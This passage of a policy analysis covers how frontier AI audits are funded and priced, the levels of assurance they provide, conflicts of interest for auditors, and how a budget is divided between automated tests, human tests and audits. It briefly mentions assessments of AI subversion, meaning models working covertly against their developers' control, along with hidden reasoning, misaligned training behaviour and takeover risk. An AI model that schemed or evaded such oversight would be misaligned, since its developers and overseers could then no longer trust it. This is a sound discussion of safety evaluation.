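Doubling the budget from $300,000 to $600,000 triples the testing. A funder with $600,000 could instead buy three audits at $200,000 each, but would get only three weeks of testing in total. As the budget grows, further increases reduce the cost per week by less, because it cannot fall below $50,000.

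Set-up also takes up calendar time. Transluce's first engagement at OpenAI lasts six weeks, and the two organisations intend to hold a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. If set-up takes two weeks the first time and one week the second, Transluce will have four weeks for its first assessment and about seven for its second. The second engagement would be about a third longer but give about 75% more assessment time.

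This favours hiring the same auditor again, but auditors who have worked with the same people for years may find it harder to criticise them. A funder can change auditors and still keep some of the saving if the developer uses standard contracts, maintains one secure environment, and documents its systems for the next auditor. A funder with only $200,000 should probably buy something that needs little access, such as a review of methods, instead of a scaled-down audit.

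### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out how much confidence a payer can buy. Its AI Assurance Levels differ in time and access, and above all in what the auditors still have to take on trust:

| Level | Time | Main access | What auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
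| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
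| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspection of hardware and sites; several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper offers its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty" and gives a single range for the top two levels.

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude after three weeks that there was no evidence a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit would reveal a glaring failure, but not a dangerous ability that takes skill to bring out or a training run the company had not disclosed. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare its written policies with what staff do. They can detect carelessness and selective reporting of good results. AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors can detect most deliberate concealment. The highest level is meant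 for cases such as an agreement between rival governments, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 it projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. If serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though the paper described both dates as uncertain.

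A payer with $1 million can buy two AAL-1 audits or, at the lowest estimate, one AAL-2 audit. Two AAL-1 audits from different organisations will probably find more failures, because the organisations try different tests. But both audits will rely on the company's statements, so if those are wrong, the second audit will probably repeat the first one's mistake. The AAL-2 audit is the better purchase if the payer mainly doubts what the company says about itself.

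Giving auditors better access cannot make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure test results reveal much about a model outside the test settings. An auditor with full access could confirm that a company ran every test honestly and still not know how the model will behave in real use.

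### What the 2026 agreements bought

The agreements developers signed in 2026 give some idea of scale, although few included a price. Apollo's six people will work about 3,840 hours if they are full time for their four months at OpenAI. At $150 an hour, the rate used earlier for a junior security tester, their time would cost $576,000. People with Apollo's expertise probably cost much more, and this figure excludes computing power and lawyers, so the full cost could well exceed $1 million.

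Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by models to work covertly against their developer's control. The claims are that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports. The length of the engagement fits AAL-2, but that level also calls for records of how the company makes decisions and interviews in several departments. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

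METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will sample saved versions of the model, records of its training and evaluation, and the output of OpenAI's monitors. It can set its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that remain internal.

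Goodfire's work is harder to count as an audit. The company will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. This may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be judging training that it had helped to correct, so a payer looking for assurance should treat the work as help with development.

The largest sum comes from Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow training, watch how Anthropic makes decisions, and talk to staff.

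The two companies describe the money differently. Accenture says in its press release that they expect to invest it "in AI safety", which could cover much more than evaluating Anthropic. The release also carries the usual warning that such expectations may not come true. If both companies each spent $200 million a year on evaluation, the combined $400 million would pay for about 400 AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimate. There are far too few frontier developers to need that many, so much of the money would have to go on hiring, training and tools. The total is therefore evidence of the companies' ambition but a poor guide to the price of an audit.

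### Payment by the developer

Developers pay for many audits themselves. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly for now. Direct payment is quick to arrange and puts the cost on the company that creates the risk.

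A fixed fee prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, pay that depends on the findings, but the auditor still wants the contract renewed. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and has a 90% chance of renewal after a favourable report but a 50% chance after a critical one. A critical report then reduces the auditor's expected income next year by $400,000.

The risk to an auditor's independence grows with a client's share of its income. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that only audited AI companies and earned equal fees from each would need ten clients to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. Even if its clients included all six companies that signed the September White House accord on AI safety, and no others, each would provide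 17% of its income. The paper accepts that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, or auditors that also do other work.

Accenture would pass this test easily, because a payment of $200 million a year would be 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But it has a different conflict of interest, because a damning report could hurt its own sales. According to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026), Accenture and Anthropic have had a broader partnership since 2025 to bring Claude into the work of Accenture's clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends strict boundaries between auditing and services such as consulting. Anthropic has at least left room for a second opinion by making the arrangement non-exclusive.

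Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture cannot reach AAL-3 while Anthropic pays Accenture directly, because AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the company under audit. Employee-like access does not change this, though it may let Accenture see much of what an AAL-3 auditor would.

Developers can also pay in computing credits, which let an auditor use their models free of charge. Credits suit long agent tests, where model usage is a large part of the bill, and they cost the developer less than their list price. But they can't cover salaries, and the auditor can spend them only on that developer's models. If the auditor uses those models both to produce evidence and to analyse it, as in the Hugging Face investigation, the analysis may have the same blind spots as the system under test. An auditor that depends on free credits also has a financial incentive to stay on good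 terms with the developer, which could withdraw them.

### Independent money

An auditor can fund its own work instead of charging the developer. METR's chief executive says METR has not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. Anthropic has been discussing pilots of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which would cover their own costs. An auditor funded this way has no contract to lose, but it must find donors and may have to turn down work when donations run short.

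METR must also match the pay of the companies it assesses, since the people it wants could work for them instead. It reportedly has roughly $71 million in commitments, compared with $13.6 million received in 2024. Donors may pay out commitments over several years, so the figures don't show a fivefold rise in annual income. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has nonetheless struggled to hire enough researchers. More donations may simply raise salaries unless some of the money is spent on training new people.

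With pooled funding, a third party pays the auditor instead of the developer. RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to fund large projects, had committed about $38 million to RAND and METR. At the lowest estimate for AAL-2, that would pay for 38 audits, but the grant also covers research on new methods and tools that other evaluators can use. Shared tools are a sensible use of pooled money because they lower the fixed cost of everyone's later audits.

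Anthropic says it would prefer long-term funding to come from pooled or government sources, and *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress on alternatives to developer payment by the end of 2026. A levy on all frontier developers could combine the advantages of industry funding and an independent body choosing the auditors. But a developer that controls access can still punish an unwelcome auditor by offering less access next time. Changing who pays does little good unless someone other than the developer also sets the terms of access.

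### Credit-rating agencies and licensed verifiers

Keller Scholl compares AI auditors to credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An agency that was too strict could lose the business to a rival. Auditors have the same incentive to be lenient when AI developers choose and pay them.

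Supporters of licensed verifiers would counter this by making dishonest reports risky for auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accreditation for auditors and a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. That body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the earlier example, criticising the client costs the auditor $400,000 in expected income. If losing accreditation would cost it $10 million, the auditor is financially better off being honest once the chance of the supervisor catching a dishonest report exceeds 4%.

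The history of the rating agencies also suggests that a licence alone is not enough. American regulators had given the leading agencies an official status before the crisis, and those agencies kept it afterwards. A licence deters bad audits only if the supervisor can recognise them and is willing to act. Acting is difficult when there are few auditors, because closing one of three would leave some developers with nobody to examine them. Licensing therefore works best when someone independent of the developer chooses its auditor and there are enough competent auditors to replace a bad one.

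### The dispute over access at OpenAI

The dispute over OpenAI's four agreements is mostly about who controls the evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall short because OpenAI in many cases approves the assessment teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. But thezvi reaches a similar conclusion, adding that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messages and that none of the four projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

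OpenAI replies that each assessor receives the access its task needs, including source code, training data and conversations with researchers. It says it developed the rules with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only a first phase. The reply has some merit, because part of what an employee can see would help a thief or a competitor, and *Frontier AI Auditing* itself recommends matching access to the scope of an audit. Six outsiders investigating subversion may not need to read everything.

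According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, but still wants employee-level access for a fully independent assessment. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may suggest employees to interview and publicly describe the limits of its work.

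The right to describe those limits helps readers discount conclusions that rest on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't help Apollo discover what is missing. If OpenAI withholds a training record as intellectual property, Apollo may be unable to tell whether the record is also embarrassing. A neutral person with full access could inspect disputed items and rule on the reason given for withholding them. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do. Either remedy would discourage developers from withholding evidence without exposing every secret.

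Auditors also need employees to feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three staff members, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. But one of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, auditors will learn less from each interview and will need more time with documents to compensate.

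### What the law requires

Few legal rules so far require anyone to buy an audit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC reports that the accord left open how to fund evaluators, how much access to give them, and to whom they should report. A company could apparently meet the pledge with one short AAL-1 audit. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its agreements with the four assessors.

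California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. It does not require them to use any, so a developer that has hired none can comply by saying so. The disclosure requirement creates some public pressure but sets no minimum spend. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that the law does not cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, so an audit of compliance with it could leave them out.

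Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. What developers pay will depend on how deep the audits have to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a yearly AAL-1 audit would cost each developer $300,000 to $600,000, and a yearly AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. If the rules accept a brief examination of documents selected by the developer, the cheapest compliant audit could cost less than either and consist mostly of set-up.

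## How developers, institutes and funders set the split

A payer with a fixed budget should divide it so that the last dollar spent on each method reduces expected harm by the same amount. If one more dollar of human testing would prevent more harm than the last dollar spent on automated testing, moving that dollar to human testing would reduce expected harm further. The rule for switching from tools to experts applies the same idea to individual findings.

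Before making this comparison, the payer has to set aside money for its legal minimums, such as the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. It also has to pay a method's fixed cost before it gets anything in return. It can't tell whether that cost is worth paying by comparing the last dollar spent on each method, so it has to work out the best split with the method and the best split without it, and choose between them.

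### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose a payer has $1 million and describes each method with the same formula:

*value = v × ln(1 + x ÷ k)*

Here *x* is spending in thousands of dollars after any fixed cost, and ln is the natural logarithm. A higher *v* means that the method prevents more harm at every level of spending. A lower *k* means that its returns start to fall sooner. Each point of value stands for the same reduction in expected harm. All the numbers are invented:

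| | *v* | *k* | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated testing | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Human testing | 6 | 150 | 0 |
| External audit | 3 | 100 | 200 |

Another thousand dollars spent on a method adds about *v* ÷ (*k* + *x*) points. If the payer divides the money equally between automated and human testing, the next thousand dollars adds 0.0073 points if spent on automated testing and 0.0092 if spent on human testing, so some money should move to human testing. The two gains are equal, at 0.0083 points, when automated testing gets $430,000 and human testing gets $570,000.

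Adding an audit leaves $800,000 to divide after the fixed cost. The payer again equalises the last dollars, this time across three methods:

| | Automated | Human | Audit, including fixed cost | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 430 | 570 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Audit with *v* = 3 | 288 | 358 | 354 | 17.8 |
| Audit with *v* = 5 | 243 | 290 | 467 | 20.0 |

With *v* = 3, the audit is not worth buying, because it adds 2.8 points but taking $354,000 from the other methods loses 3.5. If a law required the audit, the payer would have to accept a lower total of 17.8 points. Buying the audit and skipping it give equal totals when *v* is about 3.7, so the audit would be worth buying if independence raised its *v* to 5, perhaps because a health ministry would act on an auditor's report but ignore the developer's own.

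The audit with *v* = 3 would also be worth buying if the budget exceeded about $1.2 million or the audit's fixed cost fell below about $139,000. Two payers who agree about what an audit achieves can therefore both be right to choose differently if their budgets or fixed costs differ.

### Living with guesses

Nobody knows the true *v* and *k* for any of these methods, but a payer with data from past campaigns can do better than guess. If the second $100,000 of automated testing prevented 47% as much harm as the first, *k* is about 50. If it prevented 66% as much, *k* is about 150. The total harm prevented by the first $100,000 then gives *v*. The payer still has to decide how much harm each finding would have caused, which is usually the hardest part.

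Misjudging the split between two methods that the payer will use anyway loses little value. Suppose the true *v* of automated testing is 8, twice what the payer assumed. The best split would then be $636,000 for automated testing and $364,000 for human testing, with a value of 28.3. The payer's original split would still achieve 27.5, which is 3% less. A payer who wrongly skips an audit with a *v* of 5 loses 8%. Deciding whether to buy an audit therefore deserves more effort than adjusting the other shares by a few per cent.

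The same figures help set the size of the budget. At the best split without an audit, another $120,000 buys about one more point. If the payer values preventing a point's worth of harm at more than $120,000, it should ask for more money.

The formula has two weaknesses that better guesses will not fix. It adds up the value of each method as if the methods were independent, but tools can save experts' time and two methods can find the same failure. It also assumes that the first dollar spent after any fixed cost achieves the most, which is often untrue of tests that inform a decision.

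### Tests that could change a decision

A test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what somebody does. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. If it does, releasing it without an extra safeguard would cause $20 million of harm on average. The safeguard costs $1 million. Without more testing, the expected harm from skipping the safeguard is $2 million, so the developer should add it.

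A test could save the developer that $1 million by showing that the safeguard is unnecessary. How much the test is worth depends on how often it detects the ability when the model has it. Assume that it never raises a false alarm:

| Detection rate | Expected harm after a clean result | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $900,000 |
| 80% | $430,000 | $520,000 |
| 60% | $850,000 | $140,000 |
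| 50% | $1,050,000 | $0 |

The test in the bottom row detects half of all dangerous models, but it has no value for this decision because the developer should add the safeguard whatever the result. Even after a clean result, the expected harm exceeds what the safeguard costs. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 60% would make the test worth buying. Spending a little on such a test can therefore be worse than spending nothing, because the money may buy a test too weak to change the decision.

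Tests of AI agents seem to have a minimum budget below which they are uninformative. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could complete one simulated cyberattack with fewer than 30 million tokens. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the prices in the GOAD study, a 30-million-token attempt costs roughly $105 to $324. The same money would pay for twelve attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, but the payer would learn almost nothing about whether the model can carry out the attack.

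The wrong token allowance can also lead to the wrong decision. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the most capable models complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. A government that saw only the lower figure might put off warning hospitals and banks. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks when it gets more computing power. A larger allowance does not always help, since every model stopped improving within its usual allowance on a set of health questions. Whoever is paying can try a few tasks at several allowances before committing money to the full suite.

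A test may inform a later decision, or one that someone other than the developer makes. A failure found too late to affect one release can still change how the developer trains its next model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a parliamentary exchange in which a British minister said that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch, and that the government then advised companies and regulators on protecting themselves. The questioner wanted the institute to have the legal power to delay or prevent a launch. That power would make its tests more valuable, because more decisions would depend on them, but the tests already had some value without it.

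### Developers: frameworks, deadlines and outside pressure

Large developers fix part of the split in advance through their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and how they will respond if they find them. These commitments work like legal minimums, except that the company sets them itself. For example, OpenAI had to run its "blocking" alignment evaluations for Astra before staff could use the model widely, even if the evaluations were likely to reveal few failures.

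A framework also shows where further testing could matter. Another test of an ability might change what the developer does if the model is close to a threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards, but probably won't if the model is far below the threshold or has clearly passed it. Anthropic's policy of sometimes skipping uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier follows this logic.

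Release deadlines push developers to spend more of the budget on whatever finishes soonest. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who says the views are not OpenAI's, argues that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release. Competitors then catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens the most profitable period.

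Suppose a delay costs a developer $20 million a week. A human testing campaign that costs $100,000 and delays the release by a week then costs $20.1 million in total. An automated suite that costs $540,000 and finishes overnight looks cheap by comparison, even if it finds less. The developer could avoid most of the cost of the delay by starting the human testing earlier, which is probably better than replacing it.

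Governments can also delay releases, and more testing does not necessarily shorten the delay. In mid-2026, according to Hyperdimensional, the US administration had revoked public access to Fable and appeared to have restricted GPT-5.6 to a few companies, but nobody knew what a developer had to show to get a broad release. A developer in that position can't tell which tests would help. A published standard would let it compare the cost of meeting each requirement with the cost of waiting, though the developer might then neglect anything the standard left out.

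This raises the question of whose idea of safety the developer is paying for. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes situations in which a developer gets the most safety it can for the money and usefulness it gives up from those in which it does not. Slower development counts as a loss of usefulness.

In one favourable situation, a developer shares the beliefs and values of people worried about safety but has to hurry, perhaps because it fears what a competitor would do if it caught up. In another, a developer cares less about the risks but will accept safety measures up to a certain cost to satisfy staff who might otherwise quit. If those staff choose the measures, they will pick the ones they think reduce risk most for that cost. In both situations, the developer's spending roughly follows the rule of equal last dollars, so cheaper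 tests, better tests and larger budgets all improve safety.

The rule stops describing the developer's behaviour when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The developer then has a reason to buy whatever satisfies them most cheaply. Redwood Research applies this to external risk assessors. If they need to persuade an important audience, they will concentrate on the risks they can justify to it, and the company will work on the same ones.

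The audit in the invented example could be a case of this. Its *v* might rise from 3 to 5 because a ministry uses the report to stop a dangerous release. It might also seem to rise because the report reassures the public, without changing the model or how it is used. A developer under pressure might pay for the audit in either case, but only the first reduces harm. Before paying for an audit, a buyer can guard against this confusion by writing down which decision the report could change and who would make it.

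Redwood Research thinks the second kind of situation is plausibly more important. A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover could restore efficient choices, because the developer would look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. According to the post, such a law is unlikely. Companies will probably impose yearly risks of around 10% or 20%, it argues, and governments that agreed with this estimate would do something much more drastic than argue over the cap. The post offers no evidence for those figures, but the argument about incentives does not depend on them.

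The argument gives people outside the company reason to prefer measures that work even if the developer has little enthusiasm for them. A funder might therefore choose a test whose logs outsiders can check over one that would find slightly more failures if a sincere team ran it.

### Government institutes: budgets and priorities

The British and American institutes do similar work on very different budgets. UK AISI lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. According to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, the British government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough to last more than three and a half years at the current rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. If the new money covers a similar period, it will raise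 the institute's annual budget by about half.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where the most advanced AI makes them worse. When the institute chooses solutions to work on, it also considers whether a government research body is best placed to deliver them. These criteria resemble the rule of reducing expected harm, with an added concern for what others would do anyway.

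The agenda also describes how AISI divides one assessment between software and people. For hacking, AISI had built more than 80 automated tests, which give a quick view of what a model can do before release. Teams of cyber and AI specialists then probe the model to find the upper limit of its ability, and measure how little human help an agent needs to finish a task. AISI found that the quick tests often miss this upper limit. This sequence is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, provided the experts also examine some models that do poorly on the automated tests, since a poor score could come from a bad test.

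The US institute, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, puts the centre's share of NIST's $1.85 billion appropriation at $10 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes this as about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

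The administration has asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 financial year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14%. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee has also advanced a bill to write the centre into law.

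The centre's stated priorities are broader than preventing harm. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed secure deployment, protecting American AI from adversaries, promoting its adoption at home and abroad, and competing with China. If the last dollar the centre spent on each of these purposes were equally well spent, it might still test a Chinese model with little potential for harm before a more dangerous American one. That could be reasonable given its mandate, but the rule would need a measure of value that covers more than preventing harm.

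The think tank IFP has estimated what the centre would need to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. A limited version would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The larger estimate includes these main items:

| Task | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
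| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |

These come to $52 million. Most of the remainder goes to leadership, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing power. IFP sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million. At the token prices used earlier, that would pay for only 10 to 33 runs of the long hacking suite on one version of a model, unless developers provided free access. The centre would rely heavily on automated tests, but people account for most of the budget because they have to build the tests and read the results.

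IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. The current $10 million would therefore pay for 28 employees and nothing else, and an institute that small has the same problem as a very small audit.

IFP also considers what other organisations will do. It thinks the centre could employ many more people on tests for hidden backdoors before returns fell much, but keeps its staffing estimate low because outsiders can do much of that work. It assigns few staff to tests of general ability because industry already runs them well. An institute that follows this approach may spend little on a subject it considers very important. It should explain why, because others may otherwise assume from the small budget that it considers the risk small.

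More money won't help much if staff cannot use their results. ABC News reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Hyperdimensional says that for much of the period after Mythos appeared, staff were reportedly ordered to stop work and could not communicate with other agencies. Under those conditions, even a good test might not have changed any decisions.

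CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials will move to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could make tests more valuable by getting results to decision-makers sooner. But critics quoted by ABC News fear that political pressure could alter or mute the findings, leaving decisions based on worse evidence. Publishing the results would reduce that danger.

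### Funders: what a grant adds

Funders can buy assessments directly, but many of their grants pay for tools and methods that others will use. Clarke notes that the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for ARES, Faculty's tool for helping biologists test models. The grant was for automated testing, but most of its benefit should come from making human testing more productive. A funder who gave each method a separate budget could easily miss such a project.

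According to Clarke, Faculty can adapt ARES to other kinds of harm, which would spread the development cost over more campaigns. However, nobody yet knows whether it works as well on models with strong safeguards, which are the models large developers most need help with. A second grant to test this might be more useful than one to extend the tool to another kind of harm.

Grant size also limits what funders can pay for. UK AISI set up a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and nonprofits. A grant of that size is too small for even a limited audit of a frontier developer, but it could pay for a year or two of a researcher's time, or a new test that many evaluators can reuse.

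Calls for proposals show where a funder thinks existing methods fall short. AISI's *Our priority research areas*, written for a grant programme called the Alignment Project, calls for research on ways to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and ways to design systems that won't attempt them. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes one strand of this work, which covers tasks that people struggle to evaluate because of limited expertise, cost or time. Success would make human judgement cheaper for everyone who pays for it, but it may take years, which is too long for a developer with a release next month.

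A funder also needs to know whether its grant replaces money that a developer would have spent. Suppose a foundation gives $500,000 for testing that finds failures at $2,000 each, and the developer would otherwise have spent $400,000 on the same work. The grant pays for 250 findings, but 200 of them would have happened anyway. The remaining 50 cost the foundation $10,000 each:

*cost per additional finding = ordinary cost ÷ (1 − share the developer would have paid for)*

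This assumes that the developer spends none of the saved $400,000 on safety. If it spends half on other tests with the same yield, those tests produce another 100 findings, and the foundation's cost per additional finding falls to about $3,300. The foundation could ask for the developer's testing budget for previous years and make the grant conditional on the developer maintaining it. Even then, the grant might replace an increase the developer had already planned.

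A grant is less likely to replace a developer's own spending when the developer has no reason to pay for the work. Few companies would pay to publish detailed logs that help their competitors, or fund a critic they can't control. A developer has much stronger reasons to pay for tests of whether its agents delete customers' files, so a grant for those tests would probably replace much of what it would have spent.

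The question also arises when developers fund public programmes. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a British government press release, announces £5.6 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million with support from Microsoft and others. If OpenAI would otherwise have spent the £5.6 million on its own alignment research, the donation adds nothing to total spending. It may still be an improvement, because AISI chooses the projects and the researchers do not work for OpenAI. But it would be a worse use of the money if OpenAI's own staff, who have access to models that outsiders cannot study, could have done more with it.

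Gifts of computing credits affect how a budget is split as well as its size. Under the package HM Treasury announced, a new AI biosecurity laboratory gets £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory will mainly detect biological threats, not assess models, but an assessor with a similar mix of cash and credits would find automated work almost free and human work as expensive as ever. Such an assessor should therefore use more automation than one with the same total in cash, and spend most of its cash on people.

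### Work whose value is hard to measure

Critics of this approach can object that a payer who maximises a measurable yield will underfund work whose value is hard to measure. An automated tool produces a count of failures every week, while an expert who spends a month on a new threat model may produce six pages whose value may not be clear for years. Managers who have to defend a budget will find the tool easier to justify. Redwood's point about assessors and their audiences suggests that this bias could affect even people who understand the problem.

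The objection is strongest when the payer leaves such work out of the calculation. In the example without an audit, suppose the payer can't measure what human testing achieves, sets its *v* to zero, and spends the whole $1 million on automated testing. The true value falls from 18.5 to 12.2, a loss of about a third. Underestimating human testing by half would have lost only about 3%, so a rough guess is much better than setting *v* to zero.

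A fixed reserve is a simple way to avoid leaving out human testing. If the payer sets aside $300,000 for it without trying to measure the results, the true value is 17.4, and the payer recovers more than four-fifths of the loss.

Defenders of the calculation can reply that the size of the reserve is also a guess, and that people may stop questioning it once it becomes customary. If human testing turns out to have a *v* of only 1, the payer gives up about 3% of the possible value by holding the $300,000 reserve, which is a small loss for the protection. With a reserve of $700,000, the payer would give up more than a fifth.

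These results favour a modest reserve over a large one or none, but they depend on the assumption that the first dollars spent on human testing achieve the most. If experts need $400,000 to explore a field properly, a $300,000 reserve might achieve very little. A payer should therefore base the reserve on the smallest useful piece of work, such as one expert team for the weeks it needs, rather than on a round percentage of the budget.

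The payer can also adjust the reserve over time. After each release, it can list the most serious known failures and record whether the reserved work, the automated tests or an outsider revealed each one first. If the reserved work contributes nothing over several releases, the payer has some reason to reduce the reserve, although a rare threat might not have appeared in that time. If outsiders keep finding serious failures that nobody inside had considered, the reserve is probably too small, or the payer has hired the wrong people.
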